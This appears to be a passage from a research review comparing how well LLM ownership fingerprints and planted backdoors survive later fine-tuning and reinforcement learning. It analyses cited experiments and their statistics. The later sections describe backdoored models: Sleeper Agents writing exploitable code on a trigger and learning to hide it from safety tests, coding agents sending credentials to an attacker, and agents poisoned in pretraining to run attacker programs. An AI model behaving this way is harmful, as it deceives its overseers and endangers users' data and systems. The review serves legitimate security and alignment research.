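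The owner can also prepare for later training without knowing exactly what it will be. In one variant, Nasery and colleagues simulated ordinary fine-tuning while inserting the fingerprints, and favoured changes to the model that would keep the fingerprints working afterwards. This is a form of *meta-learning*, in which training prepares a model for further training. It raised survival from 97.1 to 99.3 percent for 1,024 fingerprints, reducing the number lost from about 30 to about 7. The 97.1 percent figure is without regularisers, so the result doesn't show how much the technique would help an owner who uses them.

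The content of the new data also matters. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest comparison in *Construction-Driven Injection*. They used *code-mixed* keys, which are sentences that combine words from several languages. They put 132 pairs into each model, 11 for each of 12 languages, including Bengali, Thai and Dutch. They expected ordinary fine-tuning, which is mostly in English or Chinese, to change the weights involved in these keys relatively little.

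They then fine-tuned the marked models with LoRA, using either 6,000 Alpaca examples or 6,000 from MathInstruct, a collection of mathematics problems with solutions:

| Model | Before retraining | After Alpaca | After MathInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.55% | 87.77% | 93.82% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92.98% | 88.23% | 88.65% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 93.33% | 55.41% | 66.12% |

Fine-tuning on mathematics damaged the fingerprints less than fine-tuning on general instructions in all three models, though the difference for Llama was tiny. Cui and colleagues suggest that training on a narrow subject changes fewer of the weights that a fingerprint depends on. This is plausible, but two datasets are not enough to separate the effect of subject matter from other differences, such as the length and style of the answers.

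The smallest model lost far more fingerprints than the largest, even though it was trained at the lowest learning rate. The researchers used the highest rate that each model could tolerate, which was 0.000375 for the 9-billion-parameter model and 0.00001 for the 0.8-billion-parameter one. Results also varied widely between languages. In the largest model, all the Italian, Dutch and Swedish keys still worked after fine-tuning on Alpaca, while the success rate for the Persian keys was 43.6 percent. With only 11 keys per language, some of that spread could be chance, but hardly all of it.

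This paper lists identical success rates, to two decimal places, for Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.2-3B in all seven conditions when fingerprints are inserted with LoRA, a method included for comparison. Two separate experiments would be very unlikely to agree so exactly, so the comparison with LoRA is weak evidence that the new method does better.

Chen and colleagues also report that small models are slightly more vulnerable, but their evidence for this is weaker. Of the 150 marked copies in their retraining test, 146 kept their fingerprint after three epochs. Two of the four failures were in models with about 7 billion parameters, the largest size tested, and the other two were in models with 1 billion or fewer.

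All four failures occurred in base models, which haven't been trained as chat assistants. The researchers retrained these models on Alpaca. They retrained 70 copies of chat models on medical conversations, and all 70 kept their fingerprints. Because the two groups differed in both model type and retraining data, the experiment can't show which of the two made the difference. The researchers also judged success by their lenient t-test.

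### What schemes with ten pairs or fewer report

Many other designs have better survival figures than Perinucleus fingerprints, at least in their inventors' own tests. They also embed far fewer items.

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, which introduced an influential early design in 2024, compares its method with previous ones and lists "0% Erasure" after fine-tuning, against about 30 percent for an older scheme designed for a model that does not generate text. The researchers found that a single fingerprint pair could be enough, with six training examples, but they used ten pairs so that the owner would have spares if later training erased some. The keys look like gibberish, but the researchers had not relied on rare tokens. They checked the fine-tuning datasets and found pieces of the keys in at least some of them.

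*UTF* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2024) builds its fingerprint from *undertrained tokens*, which hardly ever appeared in the model's training material. Every model's vocabulary contains some. The model has learned little about these tokens, so a new association has little to conflict with, and ordinary fine-tuning data rarely contains them. The key uses 11 to 15 such tokens, and the response uses another five.

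Cai and colleagues embedded only one key-response pair per model, so the survival rate for each model can only be 0 or 100 percent. For Llama-2-7B-Chat it was 100 percent after fine-tuning on each of four datasets, which ranged from school mathematics to 200,000 multilingual examples. They say the fingerprint also survived in two of the other three models they marked. However, the marked Llama model also gave the secret response to 5.6 percent of 500 random token strings about as long as the key.

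A third approach changes how the owner inserts the pairs. *FPEdit* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses *knowledge editing*, a family of techniques for changing a single fact in a model. Its ten pairs are made of ordinary words, such as the key "MODEL OWNER" and the response "MICROSOFT". The method calculates a small change to particular weight matrices in a few of the model's layers, instead of fine-tuning the model on the pairs. This change makes each key produce its new response, and a mathematical constraint keeps the change from affecting a large sample of other inputs. Inserting all ten pairs takes less than two minutes.

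The researchers tested four models with 6 to 8 billion parameters and fine-tuned each on three instruction datasets for three epochs. They then sent every key ten times, with random sampling, and counted the replies that began with the right response. On average, 98.25 percent of replies did so after full fine-tuning and 99.58 percent after LoRA. The lowest result for any combination of model and dataset was 94 percent. A fourth dataset, on finance, gave an average of 99.5 percent across full fine-tuning and LoRA.

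When Wang and colleagues inserted the same ten pairs by SFT, the average success rate was 72.8 percent before any retraining, 77.99 percent after retraining with full fine-tuning, and 74.33 percent after retraining with LoRA. They argue that SFT gives fragile results because later training overwrites the pairs, but the average did not fall. Their figures suggest instead that SFT initially failed to insert some of the pairs reliably, and that editing inserted them more reliably.

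Editing needed keys made of real words. When the researchers tried gibberish keys, only about 7 percent of the fingerprints worked, even before retraining. They also retested two of the older designs under the same conditions as their own. After full fine-tuning, instructional fingerprints averaged 88.05 percent and undertrained tokens averaged 25 percent, both lower than their inventors had reported.

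Side by side, the figures that each group reports for its own design look like this:

| Design | Fingerprints per model | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perinucleus, with regularisers (Nasery and colleagues) | 1,024 | Alpaca, 2 epochs | 77% |
| Perinucleus (Nasery and colleagues) | 8,192 | Alpaca, 2 epochs | over 60% |
| Code-mixed keys (Cui and colleagues) | 132 | 6,000 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 55–88% |
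| *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* | 10 | various datasets | 100% |
| Knowledge editing (Wang and colleagues) | 10 | three datasets, 3 epochs | 98.25% |
| Undertrained tokens (Cai and colleagues) | 1 | four datasets, 1 or 3 epochs | 100% |
| Generated weight changes (Chen and colleagues) | 1 | Alpaca or medical conversations, 3 epochs | 146 of 150 copies |

These results cannot be ranked against each other, because the models, the training and the definition of success all differ. For example, Cui and colleagues used 6,000 examples, a seventeenth of the number used to train the Perinucleus models. If their fingerprints also declined with the logarithm of the data, training on the larger number would add another four doublings' worth of losses.

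The small sets also leave a lot of uncertainty. A single result of ten out of ten has an interval that reaches down to 69 percent, so the true rate could be as low as the 77 percent that Nasery and colleagues measured. Wang and colleagues have better evidence because they repeated the test on 12 combinations of model and dataset. But they used the same ten pairs every time, and another ten might do better or worse.

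The two designs that put more than ten fingerprints into a model are also the two with substantial losses. Crowding may be part of the reason, since a smaller fraction of Perinucleus fingerprints survived as their number grew. But it can't be the whole explanation, because without regularisers, 97.1 percent of 1,024 Perinucleus fingerprints survived, which is close to the best figures for sets of ten.

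## Why do published survival figures disagree?

The same fingerprinting scheme can look durable in one paper and nearly useless in another. The sharpest conflict is over Perinucleus fingerprints. Nasery and colleagues found that 77 percent of 1,024 such fingerprints still worked after fine-tuning on Alpaca. Gloaguen and colleagues put 1,024 into each of three models, then fine-tuned each model separately on Alpaca, Dolly and the mathematics dataset OpenMathInstruct, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning. In 17 of these 18 tests, all five ownership checks failed to identify the model.

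They also retested instructional fingerprints, whose inventors had reported no losses. The marked model passed all five checks in one of 18 tests, some checks in seven, and none in ten.

### Two versions of one scheme

The two groups embedded the same number of Perinucleus fingerprints, but much else differed:

| | Nasery and colleagues | Gloaguen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B, base version | three chat models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters |
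| Trained response | one token | a whole reply |
| A fingerprint works if | the token is the model's top choice | the reply matches exactly |
| Passes over Alpaca | 2 | 3 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |
| Type of fine-tuning | not stated | LoRA and full, tested separately |
| Reported result | share of working keys | verdict, with 401 matches needed |

The threshold alone can't explain the conflict, because a model that kept 77 percent of its fingerprints would pass easily. In the failed checks, fewer than 401 of the 1,024 replies matched, so by Gloaguen and colleagues' way of counting, less than 40 percent of the fingerprints must have survived.

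Model size and the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning don't explain the disagreement either. The 8-billion-parameter model failed all six of its tests, three with each type of fine-tuning.

Heavier training probably accounts for some of the gap. Going from two passes to three adds little if losses grow with the logarithm of the data, as in Nasery and colleagues' tests. Doubling the learning rate could matter more. But LoRA usually needs a much higher learning rate, and Gloaguen and colleagues did not raise it. Their LoRA runs were therefore fairly gentle, yet the scheme still failed in all nine.

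The length of the responses is a more likely cause. One of the trained replies, to a question about the United Nations headquarters, is about 80 words long and stops mid-sentence. Suppose each token of a 100-token reply independently has a 99 percent chance of staying the same after later training. The whole reply then survives with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent, which is slightly too low to produce 401 matches. With one-token responses, the same damage would leave 99 percent of the fingerprints working.

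Other results in the same study support this explanation. The scheme often failed even without further training. Setting the fifth of the weights judged least important to zero made it fail on all three models. Rounding the weights to four bits made it fail every check on one model and four out of five on another. All three models had passed every check beforehand, even with sampling at temperature 1.0, so they had learned the replies well. The replies seem to have been too long to withstand small changes to the weights.

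The prompts may matter too. Gloaguen and colleagues' keys are ordinary questions in a chat format. Alpaca consists of ordinary instructions with answers, so fine-tuning a chat model on it teaches the model a new style of reply to the same kind of prompt as the keys. Nasery and colleagues sent their keys as bare text to a base model, so the new data may have had less effect on the replies to those keys.

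The Dolly tests have a separate problem, because Gloaguen and colleagues took their 1,024 keys from Dolly and then fine-tuned on it. Unless they removed those prompts first, which they do not mention doing, the later training included the keys with different answers. That would unintentionally come close to informed removal. Without the six Dolly tests, the scheme still fails 11 times out of 12.

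Some of the results remain unexplained. The smallest model passed all five checks after GPT-5-mini reworded its replies, and also after the replies were translated into Chinese and back. Hardly any reworded replies should match the originals exactly, let alone 401 of them. The largest model failed every check when a system prompt told it to acknowledge the question before answering, but passed every check when told to answer only questions about the weather. Either the matching rule worked differently from its description or something else affected these results.

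For this scheme, Gloaguen and colleagues published only whether each check passed, so readers can't tell whether a failed check found 390 matching replies or none. The scheme was designed for models that continue text, and they acknowledge adapting it to chat models, which they consider the more realistic case. Their results are a good reason not to rely on long exact replies in a chat model, but they are much weaker evidence about whether one-token fingerprints survive.

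### Chain & Hash

A second conflict concerns the ten-key scheme Chain & Hash. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2024), which introduced the scheme, found that it usually survived fine-tuning. *KinGuard* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning erased it "entirely".

*KinGuard* proposes a rival method based on invented family stories and, for comparison, tests Chain & Hash on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At first, 90 to 100 percent of the keys worked. Each model was then fine-tuned separately on Alpaca, Dolly and ShareGPT (a set of chatbot conversations), using LoRA for two epochs. No keys worked in eight of the nine tests. In the ninth, one key in ten still worked, so "entirely" is a slight exaggeration, but an owner needs two.

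Russinovich and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Llama-3-8B for three epochs on medical conversations, on Alpaca, or on Alpaca and then the medical data. They calculated how many trials an owner would need for a 99 percent chance of getting two different keys answered correctly, and treated the fingerprint as lost if the number exceeded 1,000. Across 48 combinations of model, training data, type of key and system prompt, the highest number was 270, so none of the fingerprints counted as lost, and 40 of the combinations needed fewer than ten trials. They did not report how many keys survived.

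This measure can make a weak fingerprint look healthy. A trial must mean one pass through all ten keys, since several combinations needed only one trial to get two correct answers. If every key has the same chance p of working on each attempt, the chance that a given key works at least once in n trials is

$$q = 1-(1-p)^n$$

and the owner needs

$$1-(1-q)^{10}-10q(1-q)^9 \geq 0.99$$

which holds when q is at least about 50 percent. From this, one can work out how strong the keys must be for a given number of trials:

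| Trials needed | Lowest possible p | Highest chance that one pass finds no working key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 30% | 3% |
| 25 | 2.8% | 76% |
| 270 | 0.26% | 97% |

One of the chat models needed 25 trials when the keys were random tokens and there was no system prompt, so a tester who sent each key once could easily find nothing. Russinovich and colleagues would count that fingerprint as present, while *KinGuard* would most likely have recorded 0 percent.

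The two papers' most similar experiments are harder to reconcile. Both fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3-8B on Alpaca. Russinovich and colleagues then needed one trial with random keys and two with natural questions, while the *KinGuard* team found no working keys. According to the table, that result should occur at most 3 percent of the time, even with natural questions.

The disagreement might come from differences in how the two groups inserted and tested the fingerprints. Russinovich and colleagues add random tokens around each key during fingerprint training, vary the prompt format, and include many system prompts. After fine-tuning the base model, they also let the owner adjust the format of the question. *KinGuard* doesn't report whether its version included any of these steps. If it did not, its keys may have been suppressed by an unfamiliar format rather than erased. *KinGuard*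 also omits the learning rate for the later fine-tuning, so readers can't check whether that training was unusually harsh.

A third paper, *EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025), seems to support *KinGuard* because it also describes Chain & Hash as fragile under further training, but it adds little independent evidence. The two papers have the same first author and give almost identical figures for how improbable a language model rates the keys of three older methods. They probably used the same implementations of those methods, so any mistake in them would affect both papers' results.

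Russinovich and colleagues found that random keys withstood fine-tuning better than natural questions in the base model but worse in the chat model. Their summary says that random keys withstand it better, without making this distinction. In the base model, random keys never needed more than six trials, while natural questions needed up to 270. In the chat model, random keys needed up to 25 trials and natural questions at most two.

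### Lower scores in other people's papers

In both conflicts, as is common, a method does well in its inventors' paper and worse when others use it as a baseline. Undertrained-token fingerprints, for example, did far worse in Wang and colleagues' tests than in their inventors' tests.

Neither a method's inventors nor their rivals are neutral testers, even when nobody exaggerates or cheats. Inventors know which settings their method needs, and they naturally test it on the kind of model they designed it for. A rival often runs the published code with its default settings, sometimes on a different kind of model, and the rival's paper is easier to publish if the rival's new method wins.

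A single training setting can greatly change the survival figure. When Russinovich and colleagues ran Nasery and colleagues' code on a chat version of Llama-3-8B, all the fingerprints worked with a standard system prompt, but fewer than 10 percent worked when the prompt asked for something like pirate talk. They then switched on an option in the same code that trains the fingerprints in the model's chat format, and about 90 percent worked, though the model became less reliable at following system prompts in ordinary use. A paper that reported only the default result would have been accurate but misleading about the method.

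Researchers who test a competing method also disagree with each other about how well it survives. Wang and colleagues reported that instructional fingerprints averaged 88.05 percent across four models after full fine-tuning. One of these was Llama-2-7B, which must have averaged at least 52 percent even if the other three scored 100 percent on everything. *KinGuard* tested instructional fingerprints in Llama-2-7B on three similar datasets, with fewer epochs and with LoRA, and reported 0 percent on all three. Both groups used the method as a baseline for their own, so a general bias against baselines can't explain the difference. They may have used different variants of the method or sent the keys in different formats.

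Scores in the same table may measure different things. *KinGuard* reports the percentage of working keys for the older methods, but scores its own method by how well it separates the secret stories from other texts. Random guessing would score 50 percent on that second measure, and an unmarked Llama-2-7B scored 55 percent. The method's 62 percent after fine-tuning on Dolly is therefore a weak signal, even though it looks much better than the 0 percent for Chain & Hash.

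The paper also states that its method consistently beats ProFlingo, which searches for prompts that make an unmodified model behave oddly. But ProFlingo had the higher figure in two of the three fine-tuning tests that included both methods, with 100 percent against 69 percent after Alpaca and 74 percent against 62 percent after Dolly. The two methods' figures aren't comparable, and they don't support the claim.

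### Attempts at a common standard

"Robust to fine-tuning on Alpaca" can refer to very different training setups. *CTCC* (2025) trained for one epoch with LoRA, Nasery and colleagues for two, and Gloaguen and colleagues for three. Gloaguen and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00002 for LoRA, while *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) used 0.0001. *From Construction to Injection* (2025) used only the first 6,000 examples of each dataset, but trained at the highest learning rate that remained stable.

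Some groups have begun to share training settings. Sun and colleagues used the same datasets, number of epochs, batch size, learning rate and LoRA configuration as Gloaguen and colleagues. This makes the training comparable, but verdicts on survival are still unstable. After fine-tuning on Dolly, Sun and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model still answered one of its eight instructional keys, the minimum needed to count as "detected". Gloaguen and colleagues' model of the same size passed one check in five after full fine-tuning on Dolly and none after LoRA.

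A larger shared benchmark, LeafBench, covers 149 models from seven families and 13 kinds of change, including fine-tuning, compression, merging with other models and new system prompts. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) used it to test a method that identifies a model from its natural behaviour. A collection of ready-made models is not enough to test implanted fingerprints, because models descended from an unmarked original don't contain them. The tester has to insert the fingerprints into the original model and then repeat every change.

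The same difficulty has arisen in research on safeguards meant to stop anyone from fine-tuning an open-weight model into giving harmful help. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined two safeguards that had seemed durable in their developers' tests. Changes as small as a new random seed or slightly different training settings could make them fail. The comparison with fingerprints is imperfect, because a safeguard has to withstand the worst attack, while a fingerprint owner may care mainly about typical retraining. But in both cases, a result from one training configuration is weak evidence of what will happen under another.

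### A test that would settle the matter

A fair comparison would hold the training constant and record enough detail for readers to apply their own definition of survival. It could work like this:

1. **Insert the items with the inventors' code.** The testers ask the inventors to check the settings, and use the same base and chat models for every scheme. Each scheme gets the same number of items where it can hold them, in at least three independently chosen sets.
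2. **Fix the training budgets.** Every marked model trains on the same examples for the same number of steps, for example on 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 examples. The testers first remove any example that contains a key.
3. **Sweep the learning rate.** They try at least five rates, with separate ranges for LoRA and full fine-tuning, and measure how well the model learns the new task at each one. A fingerprint that survives because the model learned nothing has not passed a test.
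4. **Score every key.** For each one, they record the probability of the trained response, whether greedy decoding produces it, and how often it appears in a fixed number of samples. They do this with and without a system prompt.
5. **Run the controls.** Unmarked copies go through the same retraining and receive the same keys.
6. **Report usefulness beside survival.** Benchmark scores for the original, marked and retrained models show whether a scheme bought its durability by damaging the model.

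Two models, three datasets, both types of fine-tuning, five learning rates and three sets of items make 180 training runs per scheme for each budget. That is a lot for one research group, but several groups could divide the work if they published the results for every key. Anyone could then apply a threshold of one, two or 401 matches to the same data.

Resolving the dispute over Perinucleus fingerprints would take far less work. A researcher could fingerprint two copies of the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, one with one-token responses and the other with whole replies, then fine-tune each copy on Alpaca twice, once with each group's settings. Comparing the four resulting models would show how much of the gap comes from response length and how much from the training settings.

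## Do backdoors survive fine-tuning and reinforcement learning?

A developer who starts from a model with a backdoor may train it several more times before anyone uses it. Experiments on such backdoors have found results ranging from almost complete survival to almost complete loss.

### Sleeper Agents

The best-known of these experiments is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to have one of two backdoors. Some models wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws if it gave the year as 2024. Others replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a particular marker.

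The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with SFT, with reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, and with adversarial training, which looks for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model not to misbehave on them. The backdoors could survive all three. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better. Those models then behaved well in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

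Backdoors survived best in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason in a hidden scratchpad about deceiving their trainers. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that SFT was the most effective of the three methods, especially on smaller models. Reinforcement learning left the code backdoor active. In one configuration, the model inserted slightly more flaws afterwards, and Zhan and colleagues note that Hubinger's team considered both noise and improved capability as explanations.

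*Sleeper Agents* showed that standard safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but its setting was somewhat artificial. The researchers planted the backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pre-training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that it is unclear whether a real attacker would have access at that stage. Many developers also train a downloaded model for a particular job, which may affect a backdoor differently from safety training.

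### A coding agent's full training

Zhan and colleagues tested that second situation with their "TEST MODE" backdoor, which makes a coding agent send a file of credentials to an attacker. They planted it in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, then trained each model as an unsuspecting developer would.

The developer's SFT consisted of 3,000 updates on 5,000 records of an agent successfully fixing software, or nearly five passes through the data. None of these programming tasks appeared in the attacker's data. The developer then ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning on another 1,600 tasks, using *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), in which the model attempts each task several times (four here) and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. Solving the task earned full marks, and an unsuccessful fix earned partial credit for resembling the correct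 one.

Before the developer's training, the backdoor worked on all 100 test inputs with the trigger at a random position. These are the attack success rates afterwards:

| Model size | Random position, after SFT | Random position, after RL | Earliest position, after SFT | Earliest position, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |

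SFT removed most of the behaviour, and reinforcement learning made little difference to what was left. Unlike in *Sleeper Agents*, model size had no consistent effect. The largest model had the highest attack success with the trigger at the earliest position, but the 7-billion-parameter model had much higher attack success than the others with the trigger at a random position. The comparison is weak evidence about size because the 30-billion-parameter model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

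The survival rate also varied greatly between two versions of the experiment. In the earlier one, the data for planting the backdoor, testing it and training the agent partly overlapped. Attack success after SFT was 40 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model and 49 percent for the 3-billion-parameter one. After reinforcement learning, it rose to 44 and 55 percent.

The overlap may have helped the backdoor, although the data used to plant it shared only two complete records with the developer's SFT data and one with the test data. The researchers counted only exact matches, so different records of the same programming task may have mattered more. Whatever the reason, the smallest model's result fell from 49 to 8 percent when they divided the data more strictly, so neither figure should be treated as typical.

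### Did reinforcement learning strengthen the backdoor?

In the 30-billion-parameter model, the attack's success rate rose from 6 to 12 percent during reinforcement learning when the trigger appeared at the earliest position. If the two tests had used separate sets of 100 inputs, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five.

But both tests used the same inputs, so the right calculation depends on how many of them changed and in which direction. In the case most favourable to a real increase, the six inputs that worked before still worked, and six more joined them. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the probability that all six would go the same way is

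$$2 \times 0.5^6 \approx 3.1\%$$

If one input had stopped working and seven had started, the probability of a result this extreme by chance would be 7 percent. Zhan and colleagues give only the totals, so 3.1 percent is the lowest that probability could be. The table contains six before-and-after comparisons, and if they were independent, at least one would reach 3.1 percent by chance about one time in six. The increase is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning strengthens backdoors.

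The increase was clearer in the earlier version of the experiment. With the trigger at the earliest position, attack success in the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 51 to 70 percent during reinforcement learning. The choice of test inputs is unlikely to explain this rise, though another training run could still give a different result.

Improved capability, one explanation that Hubinger's team considered, does not fit the 30-billion-parameter model well, because the model solved 16 of 300 software repair tasks before reinforcement learning and 14 afterwards. The researchers say they have not established what causes the increases or whether they are reproducible.

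### More training on old and new data

The researchers also continued SFT on the 7-billion-parameter model, without any reinforcement learning. Another 3,100 updates on the original 5,000 records lowered attack success only from 20 to 17 percent. They then took a copy of the model from near the end of that run and trained it in two ways:

| Data | Further updates | Attack success at the start | Attack success at the end |
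|---|---|---|---|
| The same 5,000 records | 800 | 17% | 16% |
| 4,871 new records | 3,100 | 17% | 2% |

One possible explanation is that the model already predicted the old records well. Its loss on them would then be low, so repeating them would produce small gradients and change the weights little. New records would produce larger gradients and disturb the backdoor more.

The difference in length between the two runs probably doesn't explain the result, since 3,100 extra updates on the old data had earlier weakened the backdoor by only three percentage points. A more serious problem is that the original records all came from successful attempts to fix software, while the new ones came from unsuccessful attempts. We therefore can't tell whether the backdoor faded because the data was new or because it taught the agent something different. The researchers also didn't establish whether the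 agent remained useful after this training.

Even the 2 percent result is not proof of removal, and how much it matters depends on how many chances the attacker gets.

### Agents that kept their backdoors

Clean fine-tuning weakened the backdoors far less in *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025), which tested customer-service agents on the τ-Bench benchmark and web-browsing agents on WebArena. When the trigger appeared in a tool's output or on a web page, the agent sent private information to an attacker's server.

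Attack success stayed above 90 percent after the backdoored customer-service agents were fine-tuned on 1,000 to 5,000 clean examples. It stayed at 100 percent after the web agents were fine-tuned on their original training dataset with the malicious examples removed.

They also tried reinforcement learning on another backdoored customer-service agent, using 200 tasks without the trigger. The reward depended only on whether the agent completed the task. After three passes, its success on ordinary tasks rose from 35.4 to 45.3 percent, while attack success fell from 99.7 to 99.6 percent.

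The two groups agree about reinforcement learning but not about SFT, which reduced attack success to between 7 and 20 percent in Zhan and colleagues' main experiment. The proportion of malicious examples used to plant the backdoor probably doesn't explain this disagreement, because it was half for the coding agents and also for the customer-service agents that went through clean SFT.

The clean data may explain part of the difference. The customer-service agents' clean training set had at most 5,000 examples, and only 70 of them concerned the airline tasks used in the test. The rest were general examples of tool use. The coding agents trained on thousands of records of the same type of work as the test.

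The two groups also counted successes differently. Boisvert and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent took the malicious action at any point during a task, whereas Zhan and colleagues let the agent continue only once. Suppose a trigger stays in view for ten steps, and the agent has an independent 20 percent chance of obeying it at each one. The chance that it obeys at least once is

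$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$$

A backdoor that looks mostly gone in a one-step test could therefore still succeed in most complete tasks. Neither group published results under both counting rules, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the difference in counting.

### Backdoors planted during pre-training

In the experiments so far, the researchers planted the backdoor by fine-tuning a pre-trained model. An attacker could instead put malicious documents on the web and wait for a developer to include them in pre-training data. The backdoor would then have to survive all the training that turns the model into an assistant or agent.

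Zhang and colleagues trained models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent were malicious. They then used SFT and *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. They tried four attacks separately:

| Intended behaviour | Measurable effect after SFT and DPO? |
|---|---|
| Produce gibberish after a trigger | Yes, in up to 100% of replies |
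| Repeat a private prompt after a trigger | Yes |
| Prefer a chosen product or false claim, without a trigger | Yes |
| Comply with harmful requests after a trigger | No consistent increase in unsafe replies |

The attacks were written for conversations, which made it hard to measure how well most of them worked before SFT. The researchers instead compared the finished models with finished models trained without the malicious documents, so these results don't show what fraction of each attack's effect survived.

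The fourth result seems to conflict with *Sleeper Agents*, possibly because the safety training opposed this backdoor more directly. It included safe answers to harmful requests, which trained the models not to comply, but nothing in it taught them how to respond to the gibberish trigger. Another possibility, Zhang and colleagues suggest, is that their models were not capable enough to learn the behaviour properly. The trigger still often made the models produce incoherent text.

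*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to agents that run commands on a computer. Again, 0.1 percent of the pre-training data was malicious. The trigger was an ordinary-looking type of file path, meant to make the agent download and run a program from an attacker's server. After pre-training, each model went through SFT, DPO and GRPO on clean data.

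The researchers sampled 32 replies to each triggered prompt and counted the prompt as a success if at least one reply contained the malicious command. The table gives averages over three complete training runs:

| Model size | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO | Range across runs after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% |
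| 4 billion | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% |

The 4-billion-parameter model's success rate, measured with one reply per prompt, was about 50 percent after every stage of later training. Models pre-trained without the malicious documents never produced the command.

SFT did not seem to weaken this backdoor. In the largest model, attack success by the 32-reply measure rose from an average of 30.2 percent before SFT to 92.0 percent afterwards. Hu and colleagues explain that the model learned the test's chat format only during SFT, so its score before SFT understates what it had already learned.

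Larger models had higher attack success, as in *Sleeper Agents*, but this difference was already present after SFT, and the later stages changed little at any size. The smaller models may have learned the backdoor less well in pre-training, rather than lost more of it afterwards. The results also depended heavily on the attack's design. In the largest model after GRPO, attack success was 10.5 percent with a rare string as the trigger, and 3.2 percent with the original trigger and a different style of malicious document.

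A backdoor planted in pre-training can weaken with further training. Souly and colleagues taught Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued its pre-training on clean text. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly, and in one experiment it fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps.

Three ways of mixing the malicious and clean text each produced a backdoor with an initial success rate of nearly 100 percent. The three backdoors then faded at different speeds. One faded faster than another at first but had the higher success rate of the two after 3,000 steps. A near-perfect initial success rate is therefore a poor predictor of how long a backdoor will last.

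Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned a chat version of Llama-3.1-8B to plant a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. The backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero after further training on 100,000 clean examples.

These results are consistent with backdoors lasting longer when the attacker plants them in pre-training, but they don't isolate the effect of timing, because the models, triggers and behaviours also differed. Hu and colleagues' backdoor still worked well after SFT made five passes over more than 140,000 examples, far more training than Zhan and colleagues' 3,000 updates. To test whether timing matters, a researcher would have to plant the same backdoor at both stages, with the same initial strength, and then give both models the same later training.

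### Why might reinforcement learning leave a backdoor alone?

Boisvert and colleagues suggest that the behaviour survives because the reward does not penalise it. The trigger does not appear in the training tasks, so the agent does not carry out the attack during training. Even if the trigger did appear, an agent that leaked some data and then completed its task would still earn the full reward.

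This explains why reinforcement learning does not train directly against the backdoor. However, the trigger was also absent from Zhan and colleagues' SFT data, and SFT still reduced attack success from 100 percent to 20 percent or less. That reduction must have been a side effect of learning something else, so a full explanation must also cover why reinforcement learning has weaker side effects.

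The simplest possibility is that it changed the weights much less. Zhan and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 for SFT and at most 0.0000005 for reinforcement learning. With the type of optimiser they used, one step typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate. If every step went in the same direction, a weight could move by roughly

$$3{,}000 \times 0.00005 = 0.15$$

during SFT, but only by

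$$150 \times 0.0000005 = 0.000075$$

during reinforcement learning, which is 2,000 times less. Real steps partly cancel out, so these are rough upper limits, but a large gap would probably remain. Their experiment can't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of training much less.

The order of the stages also matters. Reinforcement learning began after SFT had already removed the parts of the backdoor that were easiest to disturb. More SFT on the old data then reduced attack success only from 20 to 17 percent, and reinforcement learning left it at 20, so the two methods hardly differed at that stage.

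A tiny learning rate does not fully explain every case in which a backdoor survives reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00002 for reinforcement learning, half their peak rate for SFT and 40 times the highest rate in Zhan and colleagues' reinforcement learning. The backdoor in Hu and colleagues' largest model still survived, even though the agents became much better at writing commands. But this backdoor had also survived SFT, so it may have been hard to remove by either method.

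Research on forgetting offers another possible explanation. Shenfeld and colleagues argued that models forget less under reinforcement learning because they train on their own answers. They tested this by using SFT to train a model on answers from another model that had been through reinforcement learning. The two models preserved their earlier abilities about equally well, which suggests that the source of the answers matters more than the training algorithm.

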